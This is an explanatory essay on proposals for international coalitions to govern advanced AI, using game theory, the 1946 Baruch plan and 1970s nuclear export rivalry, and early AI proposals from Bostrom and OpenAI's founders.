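# Proposals for an international coalition over advanced AI, and the objection that rival powers would be bid against one another

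## Pooled control and bidding between states: the basic ideas

An international coalition over advanced AI would be a group of states that agree on joint rules for building, using or sharing the most capable AI systems. Researchers, companies and governments have proposed such coalitions since the 2010s, as an alternative to a race in which each great power tries to build such systems first. The proposals all face the question of whether states can share control of a technology that every great power wants when a single firm or state holds it, or whether the holder will get them to bid against one another. Both ideas reportedly came up in 2017 inside OpenAI, the company that later released ChatGPT. PC Gamer's *OpenAI reportedly kicked around an 'insane' plan to pit world leaders*, citing an article in The New Yorker, reports that a policy adviser presented ways to avoid an AI arms race and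 that the company's president proposed playing world powers against one another. OpenAI calls that characterisation "ridiculous".

Governments might bid because the stakes are so high. A state that gained a decisive advantage from AI far beyond human ability could replace today's system of rival sovereign states with a hierarchy that it leads, according to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026). That possibility alone can set off a security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes for its own safety frighten others into matching them. In 2024, a US congressional advisory body on China recommended that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire such AI first, as Katzke and Futerman note in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024).

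### The terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive work, though definitions vary. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) sets the bar at the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and tests for it with the test batteries that psychologists use on people. Other writers prefer to discuss superintelligence, a system well beyond human performance in nearly every domain. Katzke and Futerman base their argument on superintelligence because it is the clearest case in which the first state to have the technology might gain a decisive military advantage. They point out that with AGI, a state might gain more from spreading the technology through its economy than from leading in its development. A government that expects slow diffusion has less reason to race or to pay a ruinous price for being first.

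Frontier AI means the most capable models at a given time. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) defines it by capability and sets no fixed threshold for a model's size or training, because the boundary moves as the technology improves and as developers give models new tools and permissions. That definition works well enough for description, but the parties to a treaty would need a boundary they can check.

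Many proposals base that line on compute, which *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) describes as specialised chips together with the data centres and electricity that run them. The paper cites an estimate that the compute used to train machine-learning models has doubled about every six months since the early 2010s. Katzke and Futerman expect a superintelligence project to need the very largest data centres and recognisable chips, so outsiders could tell it apart from ordinary civilian AI. They concede that this would change if developers learned to spread training over many sites or found algorithms that need much less hardware.

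A coalition, in the broad sense, can include laboratories as well as states. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, uses the term in a narrower, more legal sense, in which the treaty's parties "constitute the coalition". A technical body maintains the limits on AI research and use, and an executive council takes its main decisions by consensus. This is one form of pooled control, in which members decide jointly who may build or use a technology instead of each deciding alone. Consensus gives every council member a veto over new decisions, which may reassure a government nervous about joining but may also leave the council unable to act.

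Defection is breaking the agreement for private gain, for example by building, buying or selling what the members agreed to withhold. Verification is how members check on one another, for example by inspecting sites or monitoring data centres. An inspection open enough to prove compliance may also expose military secrets, while one that exposes nothing may not reassure anybody. Katzke and Futerman, who take this tradeoff from the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, conclude that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed, because the military and civilian uses of general-purpose systems are nearly impossible to tell apart. They are more hopeful about a treaty limited to superintelligence, because no economy depends on it yet.

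### What a coalition can pool

Members can share some decisions and keep others to themselves. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) lists eight functions that international bodies might perform, from safety research to the control of inputs. The important question for bidding is which part of the technology members no longer control alone: development, deployment decisions, access to finished models, or the inputs.

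Pooling development means building advanced AI together. In its fullest form, a single global project does the frontier work while everyone outside it stays under restrictions. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) identifies an advantage of this arrangement: the members could decide how to balance new capabilities against safety research without a competitor pressuring them to move faster. The paper also warns that the project would require perhaps unprecedented coordination and, if it succeeded, could become powerful compared with any single signatory.

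States could instead keep their own laboratories but pool decisions about deployment, agreeing on which systems anyone may release or use and on what conditions. The safety standards, audits and licences in Ho and colleagues' list can serve this purpose. This arrangement would hurt national pride less than a joint laboratory would, but each member would still have a finished system that it could deploy as soon as it left.

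Access is a separate matter, because a state can use a model it did not help build. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a joint project with three tiers of membership, which reflect how much each state pays, how much technology it receives, and how early it can use the results. Such access can reward good behaviour. Ho and colleagues suggest, more speculatively, that shared access and its benefits could draw states into a system of rules they would otherwise avoid. A member could defect from such an arrangement by passing its access to an outsider.

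Lastly, states can pool control over the inputs to AI, above all chips. When Ho and colleagues wrote in 2023, export controls by the United States, Japan and the Netherlands already blocked sales of certain AI chips and chip-making equipment to China. States can control inputs without agreeing on what a model may do, and this gives the suppliers leverage over countries that never joined. It also heavily burdens civilian industry, because the same chips have both harmless and dangerous uses.

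Proposals differ on who should be in the coalition. The 2025 three-tier proposal would include the United States and its allies, and rejects a joint project between the United States and China as neither feasible nor desirable. Katzke and Futerman want an agreement that includes China. A coalition can therefore pool control among allies while still racing against a rival, and an argument that allies would hold together does not show that adversaries would.

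### The prisoner's dilemma and the assurance game

The objection that coalitions collapse usually rests on the prisoner's dilemma, a standard example from game theory. Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Futurism's *Mutual AI Destruction* reports that Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, applied the term "prisoner's dilemma" to the 2017 bidding idea. Suppose two states, A and B, each decide whether to hold back from a dangerous technology or build it. The numbers below are illustrative; higher is better, and A's payoff comes first.

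| | B holds back | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 10, 10 | 0, 12 |
| **A builds** | 12, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 12 by building and 10 by holding back. If B builds, A gets 1 by building and 0 by holding back. Building is better for A either way, and the same is true for B, so both build and each gets 1, when each could have had 10 if both had held back. This outcome is the game's only Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices from which neither side can gain by changing its own choice alone. Promising to hold back doesn't change the outcome, because A would break its promise even if it were certain that B would keep its own. The same table describes two governments dealing with a seller if "builds" is replaced with "buys".

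Cooperation can last if the states face the same choice every year and one act of defection ends restraint for good. A defector then gets 12 once and 1 a year afterwards, compared with 10 a year for continued restraint. With these payoffs, restraint is the better choice as long as a state values next year's payoff at more than 2/11 (about 18 per cent) of this year's. This assumes that the injured state can still retaliate the next year, but a technology that gave its first owner a decisive military advantage might remove that ability.

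An assurance game, also called a trust dilemma or stag hunt, differs from this game in only one payoff. Katzke and Futerman use the following numbers for a race to superintelligence.

| | B holds back | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| **A builds** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

The lone builder now gets 2 instead of 12. If A is sure that B will hold back, A prefers to hold back too. If A expects B to build, A still builds, because 1 is better than 0. There are therefore two equilibria, mutual restraint and a race, and which one occurs depends on how confident each side is that the other will hold back. Let p be A's estimate of the chance that B holds back. Holding back is then worth 10p to A, and building is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. Holding back is better whenever p is above 1/9, or about 11 per cent. If mutual restraint were worth only 3, p would have to be above 1/2.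 This is why Katzke and Futerman say that verification could be far from perfect and still work, provided that mutual restraint is worth much more than a race.

The two games need different remedies. Verification lets each side see what the other is doing but doesn't change the payoffs. That is enough in the assurance game but useless in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, where the members must change the payoffs themselves. A penalty of more than 2 on a lone builder, for example, would turn the upper table into an assurance game. Katzke and Futerman doubt that any realistic commitment between states could shift payoffs that much where survival is at stake, so their claim that the game is already an assurance game matters a great deal.

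They support that claim by arguing that three dangers reduce the value of building the system alone. Rivals might attack the project before it was finished, the builder might lose control of the system, and whoever did control it might use it to take power at home. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) ranks the outcomes the same way, with mutual restraint first, then racing alone, then a race by both, and holding back alone last. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes the underlying comparison, in which a government asks whether the better odds of winning outweigh the added risk of catastrophe. Nobody has measured either quantity, and a government that trusts its own engineers may well value building alone at 12 where these writers value it at 2.

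States can also race out of fear, without any ambition to dominate. In an example from Katzke and Futerman, the United States sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of a superintelligence it builds, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if it does not. If it considers these outcomes equally bad, it will build, accepting a 10 per cent risk of disaster to avoid a 20 per cent one.

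Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in the preprint *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, treat the game between states as one that can change over time. In their two-state model, which game the states face depends mainly on how large the harm from losing control looks relative to the value of winning safely. When that harm looks small, a race is the only stable outcome, especially if the states are closely matched. When it looks larger, the situation becomes a game of trust, and when it looks larger still, both states pause out of self-interest. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, find a similar progression for two competing firms. Roussel and colleagues also find a case that neither table captures, in which the leader is secure enough to pause but the laggard sees an opportunity and races. They think perceptions are moving towards restraint, but that the room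 for a moratorium is limited at present.

### Three kinds of bidding

So far the states have only chosen between building and holding back. Bidding adds a third party or makes one of the states a seller. Writers use the word "bidding" for situations that have little in common.

In the version reported from OpenAI in 2017, one seller has the technology and several governments compete to fund or buy it. The seller's gains can be very large, because a government that loses the contest ends up worse off than if nobody had bought. Economists call such a loss, which falls on someone outside the transaction, a negative externality. To avoid it, a government may pay far more than the technology itself is worth to it, and auction theory studies how far a seller can exploit this. Governments defect by buying, and the seller has a reason to keep them unsure of one another, since in an assurance game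 doubt about whether the others will hold back can be enough to make a government buy.

Supplier states can also compete for the same customers, which benefits the buyers. Suppliers may cut their prices, but they can also relax the conditions of sale, such as inspections or a ban on resale, which is the greater danger for a coalition. The chip agreement in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* would let its members withhold advanced chips from a "compute haven", a country that offers developers data centres without regulation. The agreement works only while all the suppliers keep to it, and one of them could make a lot of money by selling anyway. The haven also competes for customers, by offering lax rules. *What should be internationalised in AI governance?* lists this problem, regulatory arbitrage, among four factors that give states a reason to govern AI jointly.

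A smaller state can play large powers against each other without having any advanced AI to sell. It only needs something they both want, such as a site for data centres with cheap electricity or its signature on a treaty. A signature can be very valuable. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* observes that if restrictions end only once a particular state has joined a global project, that state gains considerable influence over how long the restrictions last. The large powers bid with money, chips or protection, and the coalition may survive this, since states routinely offer inducements to win a reluctant member's consent. The bidding becomes dangerous when the large powers start to outbid each other by offering what they had agreed to withhold.

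An agreement among buyers could stop a single seller from making them bid against one another, but it would not stop exporters from undercutting one another. The exporters would need to agree on common terms of sale. Evidence about one problem also doesn't easily apply to the other. Suppliers have relaxed their safeguards to win orders, which shows that commercial rivalry can weaken an agreement, but this is weak evidence that one AI developer could make Washington, Beijing and Moscow bid for the same system.

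## 1945 to 1978: nuclear plans for shared ownership, and exporters who undercut one another

In 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, proposed placing the dangerous parts of the technology under an international authority. The Soviet Union refused. By the mid-1970s Western exporters were competing for reactor orders, and some offered customers equipment that could also produce material for bombs. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) notes that some later designs for AI institutions explicitly revive the 1946 plan, while other researchers take its failure as a warning.

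### An authority that would own the dangerous work

The scheme came from a committee that the US secretary of state set up in January 1946 under his deputy, Dean Acheson. The committee gave the work to five consultants under David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power corporation. One of the five was J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed the wartime bomb laboratory at Los Alamos. Historians call the result the Acheson–Lilienthal report.

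Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946), in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, concluded unanimously that inspection alone could not enforce a treaty banning the bomb, which was the remedy most people then had in mind. A reactor that produces heat for a power station can also produce plutonium for a bomb, so the civilian and military routes share most of their mines and plants. Inspectors would have to work out what the operators intended to do with the product. They would also need to know as much as the operators did, in a science that was changing quickly, or they might fail to recognize a factory that worked on a principle they had never heard of.

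The human problems seemed even worse. The consultants cited an estimate that a single plant separating uranium by diffusion would need 300 inspectors, and they doubted that able people would want a job made up of policing and auditing. Foreign inspectors would have to question citizens of every rank and keep track of scientists, which Americans would probably resent as much as anyone. Each government would also suspect the others of cheating, which would give it a reason to start a secret programme.

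The consultants therefore wanted to take the dangerous work away from governments. An Atomic Development Authority would own or lease the world's uranium and thorium and run the mines and refineries. It would also run the plants that made plutonium or enriched uranium, which contains a higher share of the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Only the Authority could do research on atomic explosives. Inspectors would have a much easier task because they would no longer have to judge anyone's intentions. Any uranium mine the Authority did not run would be a violation, whatever its owner said the ore was for. Once a violation was found, other states would have time to respond, alone or together.

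Governments and companies would keep the safer activities, such as the medical use of radioactive materials, small research reactors, and power reactors running on "denatured" fuel, which the Authority would have made unsuitable for bombs without further processing. The consultants estimated that a state would need two or three years to turn the fuel from one such reactor into a small number of weapons. They expected the line between safe and dangerous work to move as the science advanced, so their plan gave the Authority its own laboratories to help it learn of any new route to a bomb before a government did.

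The plan also dealt with commercial rivalry. Barnard and colleagues wrote that uranium and thorium were "already a matter of extreme competition between nations". The Authority would mine all the ore and lease out the fuel, so governments could not lawfully bid against one another for uranium, and no exporter could offer laxer terms than another. Governments would still have competed over where the Authority put its plants, since about half of all atomic power would come from plants under its control. Because a host country might seize a plant, the plan would have spread the plants and stockpiles so that no state would gain a large advantage over the others by taking those on its own soil.

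The United States would have to give up its secrets in stages as the plan took effect. Acheson's committee estimated that the first disclosures might shorten a five-year bomb programme by as much as a year in a country that already had the necessary industry and raw materials. In Atomic Archive's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, the consultants said they thought the American monopoly was ending anyway and that their plan would only bring the date forward. Neither group set a date for the United States to stop making bombs.

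### Baruch's penalties and the Soviet reply

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier and longtime presidential adviser, to present the American plan. Baruch did so on 14 June 1946 before the twelve-state UN Atomic Energy Commission. He kept the international authority but added punishments. In the speech, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he listed five offences, including illegal possession of a bomb and seizure of one of the Authority's plants. He also insisted that no state should be able to veto an offender's punishment. Under the UN Charter, the Security Council could impose penalties only if all five great powers agreed, so the Soviet Union could block them. Baruch argued that a state which seized a plant might have a bomb within twelve months, too soon for a long debate.

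The consultants had relied mainly on early warning, which is most useful to states that would rather cooperate if they could trust one another. Baruch also wanted any state that built alone to expect to lose by it. But abolishing the veto would not have made a great power much easier to punish, since the only sanction likely to stop one was war. Time's *International Faces to the Sun* reported at the time that delegates who had warmly applauded the speech were privately calling the veto clause "unrealistic".

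Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied five days later with a draft treaty that put disarmament before control. Governments would outlaw the production and use of atomic weapons and destroy existing stocks within three months, according to a press report of the time, *Russian Views on Atomic Energy*. Within six months they would pass laws with severe penalties for violations. Baruch had offered to stop making bombs and dispose of existing ones only after a system of control was working.

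Each side wanted the other to take the step that was hard to reverse. If the ban came first, the United States would destroy its bombs before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building its own. The United States was also demobilising its army quickly and relied on the bomb to offset Soviet troops in Europe, according to OSTI's *International Control*, a history from the US Department of Energy. If controls came first, the Soviet Union would have to open its territory and hand over its uranium while the United States still had its weapons. It would also have to trust an international body to decide when each stage was complete, and it could expect to be outvoted in that body.

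The Soviet position shifted during the autumn. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, a commentary on documents from Stalin's files, reports that Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, a scientific adviser to the Soviet delegation, warned in October that his side looked weak because it seemed to oppose all verification. In November, Foreign Minister Vyacheslav Molotov asked Stalin for permission to propose permanent international control with special inspection bodies, within the Security Council system, and Stalin agreed. By the end of the year, Gromyko had accepted that inspectors could make routine decisions by majority vote.

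### The vote, and why the plan failed

On 30 December 1946 ten members of the commission approved a report based on Baruch's proposals. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained. Kihss (1946), in *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*, reported in the New York Herald Tribune that the veto over punishments was the only major disagreement left. According to a cable home from the Australian Delegation, United Nations (1946), Gromyko also objected that the report did not place the control system within the Security Council system, and that the ban on weapons should come first. The cable is the better guide to how far apart the two sides were, because they had disagreed about the order of the steps since June.

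The report went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could block it, and the plan had effectively failed by early 1947. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, conclude from these years that radical schemes for international control can win broad support. That support did not include the Soviet Union, the country most likely to build the bomb next.

Historians disagree about the cause. One explanation is that Stalin would have rejected any terms. He had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch's speech. Forty years later, according to the Wilson Center, Gromyko had no doubt that Stalin would have gone on building a bomb whatever the plan offered. In Gromyko's view, Stalin also understood that Truman meant to keep the American weapons. If Stalin built the bomb because he believed this about Truman, the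 two countries were in something like the assurance game, and a more convincing American offer might have helped. If he would have built it whatever Truman did, they were in a prisoner's dilemma, and a more convincing offer would not have helped.

Another explanation puts more weight on American conduct. Molotov publicly called the plan a device for preserving the American monopoly, and *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* reviews a recent study which concludes that the Soviet Union rejected it for much the same reason. The timing of the Soviet bomb programme suggests that Stalin would have refused anyway, but Washington never made a better offer, so the timing cannot prove that one would have failed.

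The failure is much better evidence about whether rivals can pool control than about whether they would be bid against one another, because the government that held the technology did not want to sell it. Commercial competition came later, with civilian reactors.

### Atoms for Peace: access in exchange for safeguards

The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, and the United Nations dissolved its Atomic Energy Commission in 1952. In December 1953 President Dwight Eisenhower proposed a more modest plan to the General Assembly, in a speech known as Atoms for Peace. Governments with nuclear material would contribute some of it to an international agency, which would make it available for electricity, medicine and agriculture. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) was established in 1957, with both the United States and the Soviet Union as members.

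Countries that received help with civilian nuclear technology through the IAEA accepted safeguards in return. They promised not to put the help to military use, kept accounts of their nuclear material and let inspectors check those accounts. The IAEA did not own the world's uranium, and it could not stop a government from building its own plants. The 1946 consultants had rejected a similar system, in which international inspectors would check activities that remained under national control. But the IAEA asked much less of governments than the consultants' own plan had, and the two superpowers were willing to join it.

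Eisenhower's pool of nuclear material never became the main source of supply. Exporting countries mostly dealt directly with customers, so the conditions of a sale depended heavily on what each exporter demanded. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 required its members to export nuclear materials and equipment only under IAEA safeguards. It left important gaps, which the National Security Archive's *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative* (2014) describes. The treaty did nothing to discourage exporters from selling the most sensitive equipment under safeguards, and its export rules did not specifically cover technology, such as the know-how to run a plant. France, a major exporter, had refused to sign.

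### The reactor and reprocessing sales of the 1970s

American officials worried most about enrichment plants, which can enrich uranium for bombs, and reprocessing plants, which extract plutonium from used reactor fuel. A buyer of either could obey the rules for years and still end up close to a weapon.

The Zangger Committee, a group of exporters within the NPT, had drawn up a "trigger list" of goods that they would sell only under safeguards. In March 1974, before any of the decade's most disputed sales had gone through, officials on a US interagency committee feared that the group's members might abandon the list if they thought France would "undercut them" by selling the same goods without safeguards to countries outside the treaty. That expectation alone could lead them to abandon it, even if France made no such sales.

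Two months later India exploded a nuclear device, which it called peaceful. The plutonium came from a reactor that Canada had supplied, and the United States had provided heavy water, which the reactor needed to run. Secretary of State Henry Kissinger admitted to his Canadian counterpart that American safeguards had been "lousy". As far as these documents show, neither country had relaxed its terms to win an order over the other, so India's test is better evidence of weak safeguards than of undercutting. The test convinced governments that civilian exports could lead to a bomb.

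The clearest case of undercutting was West Germany's sale to Brazil. In June 1975 the West German government agreed to supply up to eight power reactors, along with enrichment and reprocessing technology. The American company Westinghouse was already building Brazil's first power reactor, but US policy barred it from offering either technology. West Germany strengthened the safeguards under American pressure but went ahead with the sale, even after President Jimmy Carter tried to stop the enrichment and reprocessing transfers in 1977. Financial and technical trouble later shrank the programme. By the early 2000s Brazil had completed only one of the eight reactors, and it never got the commercial reprocessing plant.

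In early 1976, by contrast, South Korea gave up the reprocessing plant it had agreed to buy from France. The United States had found it easier to put pressure on South Korea than on France. It warned the South Korean government that going ahead would endanger American help with its civilian reactors and could damage the wider relationship, which included the American troops defending the country.

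Pakistan was harder to persuade. Its rival India had just shown that it could make a bomb, and Pakistan's prime minister, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, rejected American appeals to give up the reprocessing plant he was buying from France. In 1976 Kissinger warned him that aid was at risk and offered combat aircraft, but Bhutto did not give way. The United States also pressed France, which eventually asked Pakistan to accept a different design that would not yield pure plutonium. Pakistan refused, and in 1978 France stopped the sale. By then Pakistan was also pursuing enrichment. In 1978 and 1979 British officials discovered that the engineer A. Q. Khan's network was trying to buy inverters, electrical devices that enrichment machines need.

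### The London Club

In August 1974 Kissinger decided to bring the main exporters together to agree on common terms. The group met in London, became known as the London Club, and is now the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Kissinger chose a small, discreet meeting over a large public conference, probably because a few suppliers could agree more easily. The seven founding members were the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France, West Germany, Canada and Japan.

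The meeting depended on France, because West Germany would attend only if all the key suppliers did, and American officials thought Japan was also unlikely to join without the French. These governments were in something like an assurance game, since each was more willing to restrain its exports if its competitors did the same. By December 1974 the Soviet Union had agreed to attend. It was not yet a major exporter, but the Americans thought it could become one.

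France had its own reasons to cooperate. Kissinger's advisers believed that it wanted to remain the only nuclear-armed state in Western Europe, and that the spread of enrichment plants would hurt its own investments in enrichment. It also needed American highly enriched uranium for its civilian programme. But French officials feared appearing to join a cartel of nuclear "haves" and being isolated at the meetings. In April 1975 Kissinger promised them that the group would decide by consensus, keep its meetings confidential and leave existing contracts alone. The National Security Archive concludes that he had no choice, because the group could not work without France. His promise left the French sale to Pakistan outside the new rules, so governments had to deal with it bilaterally, as they did with the German sale to Brazil.

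The members then quarrelled over how much a customer should have to put under safeguards. Canada wanted "full-scope" safeguards, which would cover every nuclear facility in the buyer's country. France would accept safeguards only on what the supplier had sold and on material produced with it, because the Canadian proposal would in effect impose the NPT on countries that had refused to sign it. Under the French terms, a buyer could run a safeguarded reactor beside an unsafeguarded plant of its own. France could block the stricter standard under the consensus rule, and the United States did not press the point for fear of losing France.

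The members agreed on their guidelines in November 1975. They would ask buyers for assurances that they would not make nuclear explosives, sell items on the trigger list only under IAEA safeguards, show "restraint" in exporting sensitive technology, and consult one another about difficult cases. George Vest, the American official who led much of the negotiation, wrote that the guidelines closed many loopholes but could not stop a country from developing the technology by itself. The guidelines had no force in international law, and each government applied them through its own export policy. The trigger list also left out dual-use goods (those with both nuclear and ordinary industrial uses), such as the inverters that Khan's network tried to buy a few years later.

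In 1976 the group admitted seven more countries, including Sweden and three Soviet allies. That year the United States lobbied members for a long-term halt to exports of enrichment and reprocessing technology. France supported the idea and announced in December that it would authorise no new sales of reprocessing plants. West Germany was reluctant because of its agreement with Brazil, but made a similar announcement in June 1977 while keeping that agreement. Other members' restraint probably made these decisions easier, because neither country had to fear losing the business to the other.

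The IAEA published the guidelines in February 1978, which is why they often carry that date. Members had agreed to publication partly to answer complaints from developing countries about a "secret cartel". The group then stopped meeting because its members could not agree on the next steps, including full-scope safeguards. It did not meet again until the Gulf crisis of 1990 and 1991, when the discovery of Iraq's nuclear programme created support for tougher controls. It later adopted full-scope safeguards, but then granted India an exception.

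Exporters did undercut one another, and a small group of them partly contained the practice. The group deserves only some of the credit, since its rules did not apply to the contracts that had caused the most alarm, and American pressure did much to end the sales to South Korea and Pakistan. It mainly helped with new sales, because members could refuse an order with less fear that a competitor would take it. This was possible because few countries could supply a complete plant and their governments controlled the exports. The Soviet Union had rejected international ownership in 1946 but joined the suppliers' talks from the start. It had much less to give up this time, since the guidelines did not restrict its own weapons and plants.

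## 2014 to 2017: the first proposals for shared control of advanced AI

The first proposals for sharing control of advanced AI came before anyone had built such a system or knew who would. By contrast, the United States already had the bomb when its officials planned the international control of atomic energy in 1946. No country yet had a lead in advanced AI to give up, but a formal agreement was hard to imagine while so few people took the prospect of such systems seriously. Most of the proposals came from individuals, including a philosopher, the founders of a new laboratory and a cognitive scientist. They paid much more attention to races between developers than to the possibility that a developer might sell its work to rival governments.

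### Bostrom's case for collaboration

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, made a detailed case for collaboration in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. His main concern was the control problem, which is how to design a system far more capable than people so that it does what its designers intend. He and two colleagues showed in a formal model that a project that fears a competitor may neglect this problem to move faster. A project may hurry even if the competitor does not exist. Bostrom thought the Allies would probably have built the atomic bomb more slowly if they had not wrongly believed that Germany was close to having one.

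Developers who worked together would have less reason to hurry, so they could spend more on safety and share what they learned about the control problem. Collaboration would also reduce the risk of war. If one nation pulled ahead in a winner-take-all contest, its rival might attack its project out of desperation, and the leader might anticipate this and strike first.

Bostrom also expected a broad project to share its benefits more widely. Its sponsors would presumably insist on a fair share for themselves, and a larger membership would have to give up less to help those outside it. If 90 per cent of humanity already belonged, the members could bring everyone else up to their own level by giving up at most 10 per cent of what they had. He thought fairness required some sharing in any case, because whoever builds a superintelligence puts everyone at risk, including people who never agreed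 to it.

Bostrom also appealed to self-interest. He argued that superintelligence might make so many resources available that most people would prefer a guaranteed small share to a tiny chance of owning everything. A government that expects a good share whoever wins has less reason to bid high to be first. Bostrom admitted that the argument fails for people who care about their rank, since no amount of wealth can put everyone at the top. This is a serious problem for rival states, because even if both become richer, they cannot both have a military advantage over the other.

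### Who would join, and when

Bostrom doubted that such a project would be easy to start. Countries had built the International Space Station and the Large Hadron Collider together mainly to share the cost, and neither had comparable military importance. A country might stay out of a joint AI project because it believed it could succeed alone, or because it feared that other members would use ideas from the joint work in secret projects of their own.

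That last fear concerns a defector that would build the technology for itself. Bostrom did not discuss a member that sells access to an outsider, or a company that makes several governments bid against one another. His answer to leaks was extreme security. The project might have to isolate its scientists physically and let them communicate with the outside world only through a single monitored channel. He thought such security might be nearly unattainable at the time, though better surveillance and lie detection could make it possible later in the century.

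Trust was another obstacle. At the Reykjavík summit in 1986, President Ronald Reagan offered to share his planned missile defences with the Soviet Union. Mikhail Gorbachev did not believe him, because the Americans would not even share their technology for milking cows. The United States did develop the atomic bomb with Britain and Canada, but hid it from the Soviet Union, which was also its ally at the time. Bostrom concluded that states might need a close relationship before they could share a technology this important. He did not think every country had to join, because a well-funded group could have a good chance of finishing first, especially if rival projects had to stay small to avoid detection.

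The best time to agree was also unclear. Every country can see an advantage in promising to share before anyone knows who will win, but a country close to success has much less to gain from doing so. Yet governments were unlikely to sign a worldwide agreement before they took superintelligence seriously, and a joint project might make the dangerous technology arrive sooner.

Bostrom therefore suggested starting with a moral norm, the "common good principle". Under this norm, developers should build superintelligence "only for the benefit of all of humanity" and in the service of ethical aims that most people can accept. *Superintelligence 28*, an online reading group's discussion of the chapter, reproduces the principle. A company could act on it by promising to distribute any profits above, say, a trillion dollars a year to everyone. The promise would cost the company almost nothing now,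 because hardly any company will ever earn that much. States could make a similar promise about extreme economic growth. Bostrom hoped that governments would eventually turn the principle into treaties with verifiable requirements.

At this first stage, members would pool only the benefits. Anyone could adopt the principle, and each developer would still decide what to build and who could use it. A company could sell its system to the highest-bidding government and still keep its promise by sharing whatever it earned above the ceiling.

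The phrase "all of humanity" would also cause trouble in practice. *International Cooperation vs. AI Arms Race* gives the hypothetical example of Americans objecting to including Chinese people's values in an AI's goals. The paper suggests that an idealised procedure, based on what people would want if they were more enlightened, would probably include those values in the end, but that a cruder democratic decision would be less likely to do so.

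Miles Brundage, a researcher on AI policy, questioned the case for a secretive joint project in comments that *Superintelligence 28* reproduces. He thought such a project made sense if AI could improve very quickly once researchers found the right approach, but much less sense if progress came in many small steps. He also doubted that safety and speed always conflict, since customers might reward careful companies. A software developer in the same discussion expected a multinational team to write poor software. He preferred a single team in one place, with outside teams studying its code for flaws. Members would then share oversight but leave development to one group, which would make that group's host country very powerful.

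### OpenAI's founding argument

In a blog post in March 2015, Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, called on the US government and all other governments to regulate the development of superhuman AI. Companies would periodically show regulators what their systems could do, and governments would fund groups that followed the safety rules. Each government would regulate separately, and the proposal included no joint authority over them.

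Two months later Altman emailed the entrepreneur Elon Musk about a "Manhattan Project" for AI. Andrew Marantz of The New Yorker recounts the message in WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman’s Trust Issues at OpenAI* and explains that Google or China stood in for Nazi Germany, depending on the context. In the email, which later became an exhibit in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Altman wrote that someone other than Google should build the technology first, and that it could belong to the world through a nonprofit. The original Manhattan Project was a secret military programme that shared its results with very few governments, so the comparison fitted the race with Google better than the idea of common ownership.

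The founders planned for a much smaller group to govern the technology than the phrase "belong to the world" suggests. In June 2015 Altman proposed that a foundation own the technology and that five people, including himself and Musk, decide how to use it when the right use was unclear. In November he described a board of himself, Musk and the researcher Ilya Sutskever, who would together elect two outsiders. According to an email that OpenAI (2024) published, the bylaws would require the board's consent before anyone released technology that might endanger humanity, and the researchers' employment contracts would refer to this rule.

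This rule is closer to a restriction on sales than anything in Bostrom's book. An employee who secretly passed a dangerous system to a foreign government would presumably have broken it. But the board could have approved such a transfer without giving any government or member of the public a vote. The founders planned to hold the technology on the world's behalf, which pools control much less than joint decisions by states would.

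OpenAI's founders wrote in their December 2015 announcement that AI should be as broadly and evenly distributed as possible. In an interview quoted in Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Musk argued that the best protection against misuse was to give AI to as many people as possible, so that no individual or small group could have an "AI superpower".

Wide distribution would be a strong defense against a seller who wants governments to bid against one another, because nobody pays much for exclusive access to something that everyone can download. But a coalition's members could then no longer keep the technology from a hostile state or attach conditions to its use.

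### Does openness ease a race or sharpen it?

Bostrom examined this strategy in his 2017 paper. By openness he mainly meant releasing source code and publishing scientific ideas as soon as practical. He agreed with Musk that openness would make a monopoly less likely, but he thought it would also narrow the gap between competitors, which could be dangerous in the final stages of a race.

Suppose a system works but needs another six months of research before its developers can control it. A developer with a two-year lead can stop to do that research. If everyone has the same algorithms, the lead may be only a few weeks, and a developer that stops will probably lose it to a less careful one. The same problem arises if the safe version of a system runs a hundred times more slowly than the unsafe version. Openness also puts more developers near the front, making it more likely that at least one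 will go ahead without safeguards. A larger group would also find it harder to agree on restraint than a small one like the nuclear exporters of the 1970s, who began their talks with only seven governments.

Bostrom saw another risk in a world with many independent powers. If some future technology made it cheap to engineer a devastating microbe and very expensive to defend against one, somebody would probably release it eventually. Preventing this might require a worldwide authority, which he expected would be easier to establish if few actors had advanced AI at the start. He tentatively concluded that, on balance, a closer race would make a catastrophe more likely.

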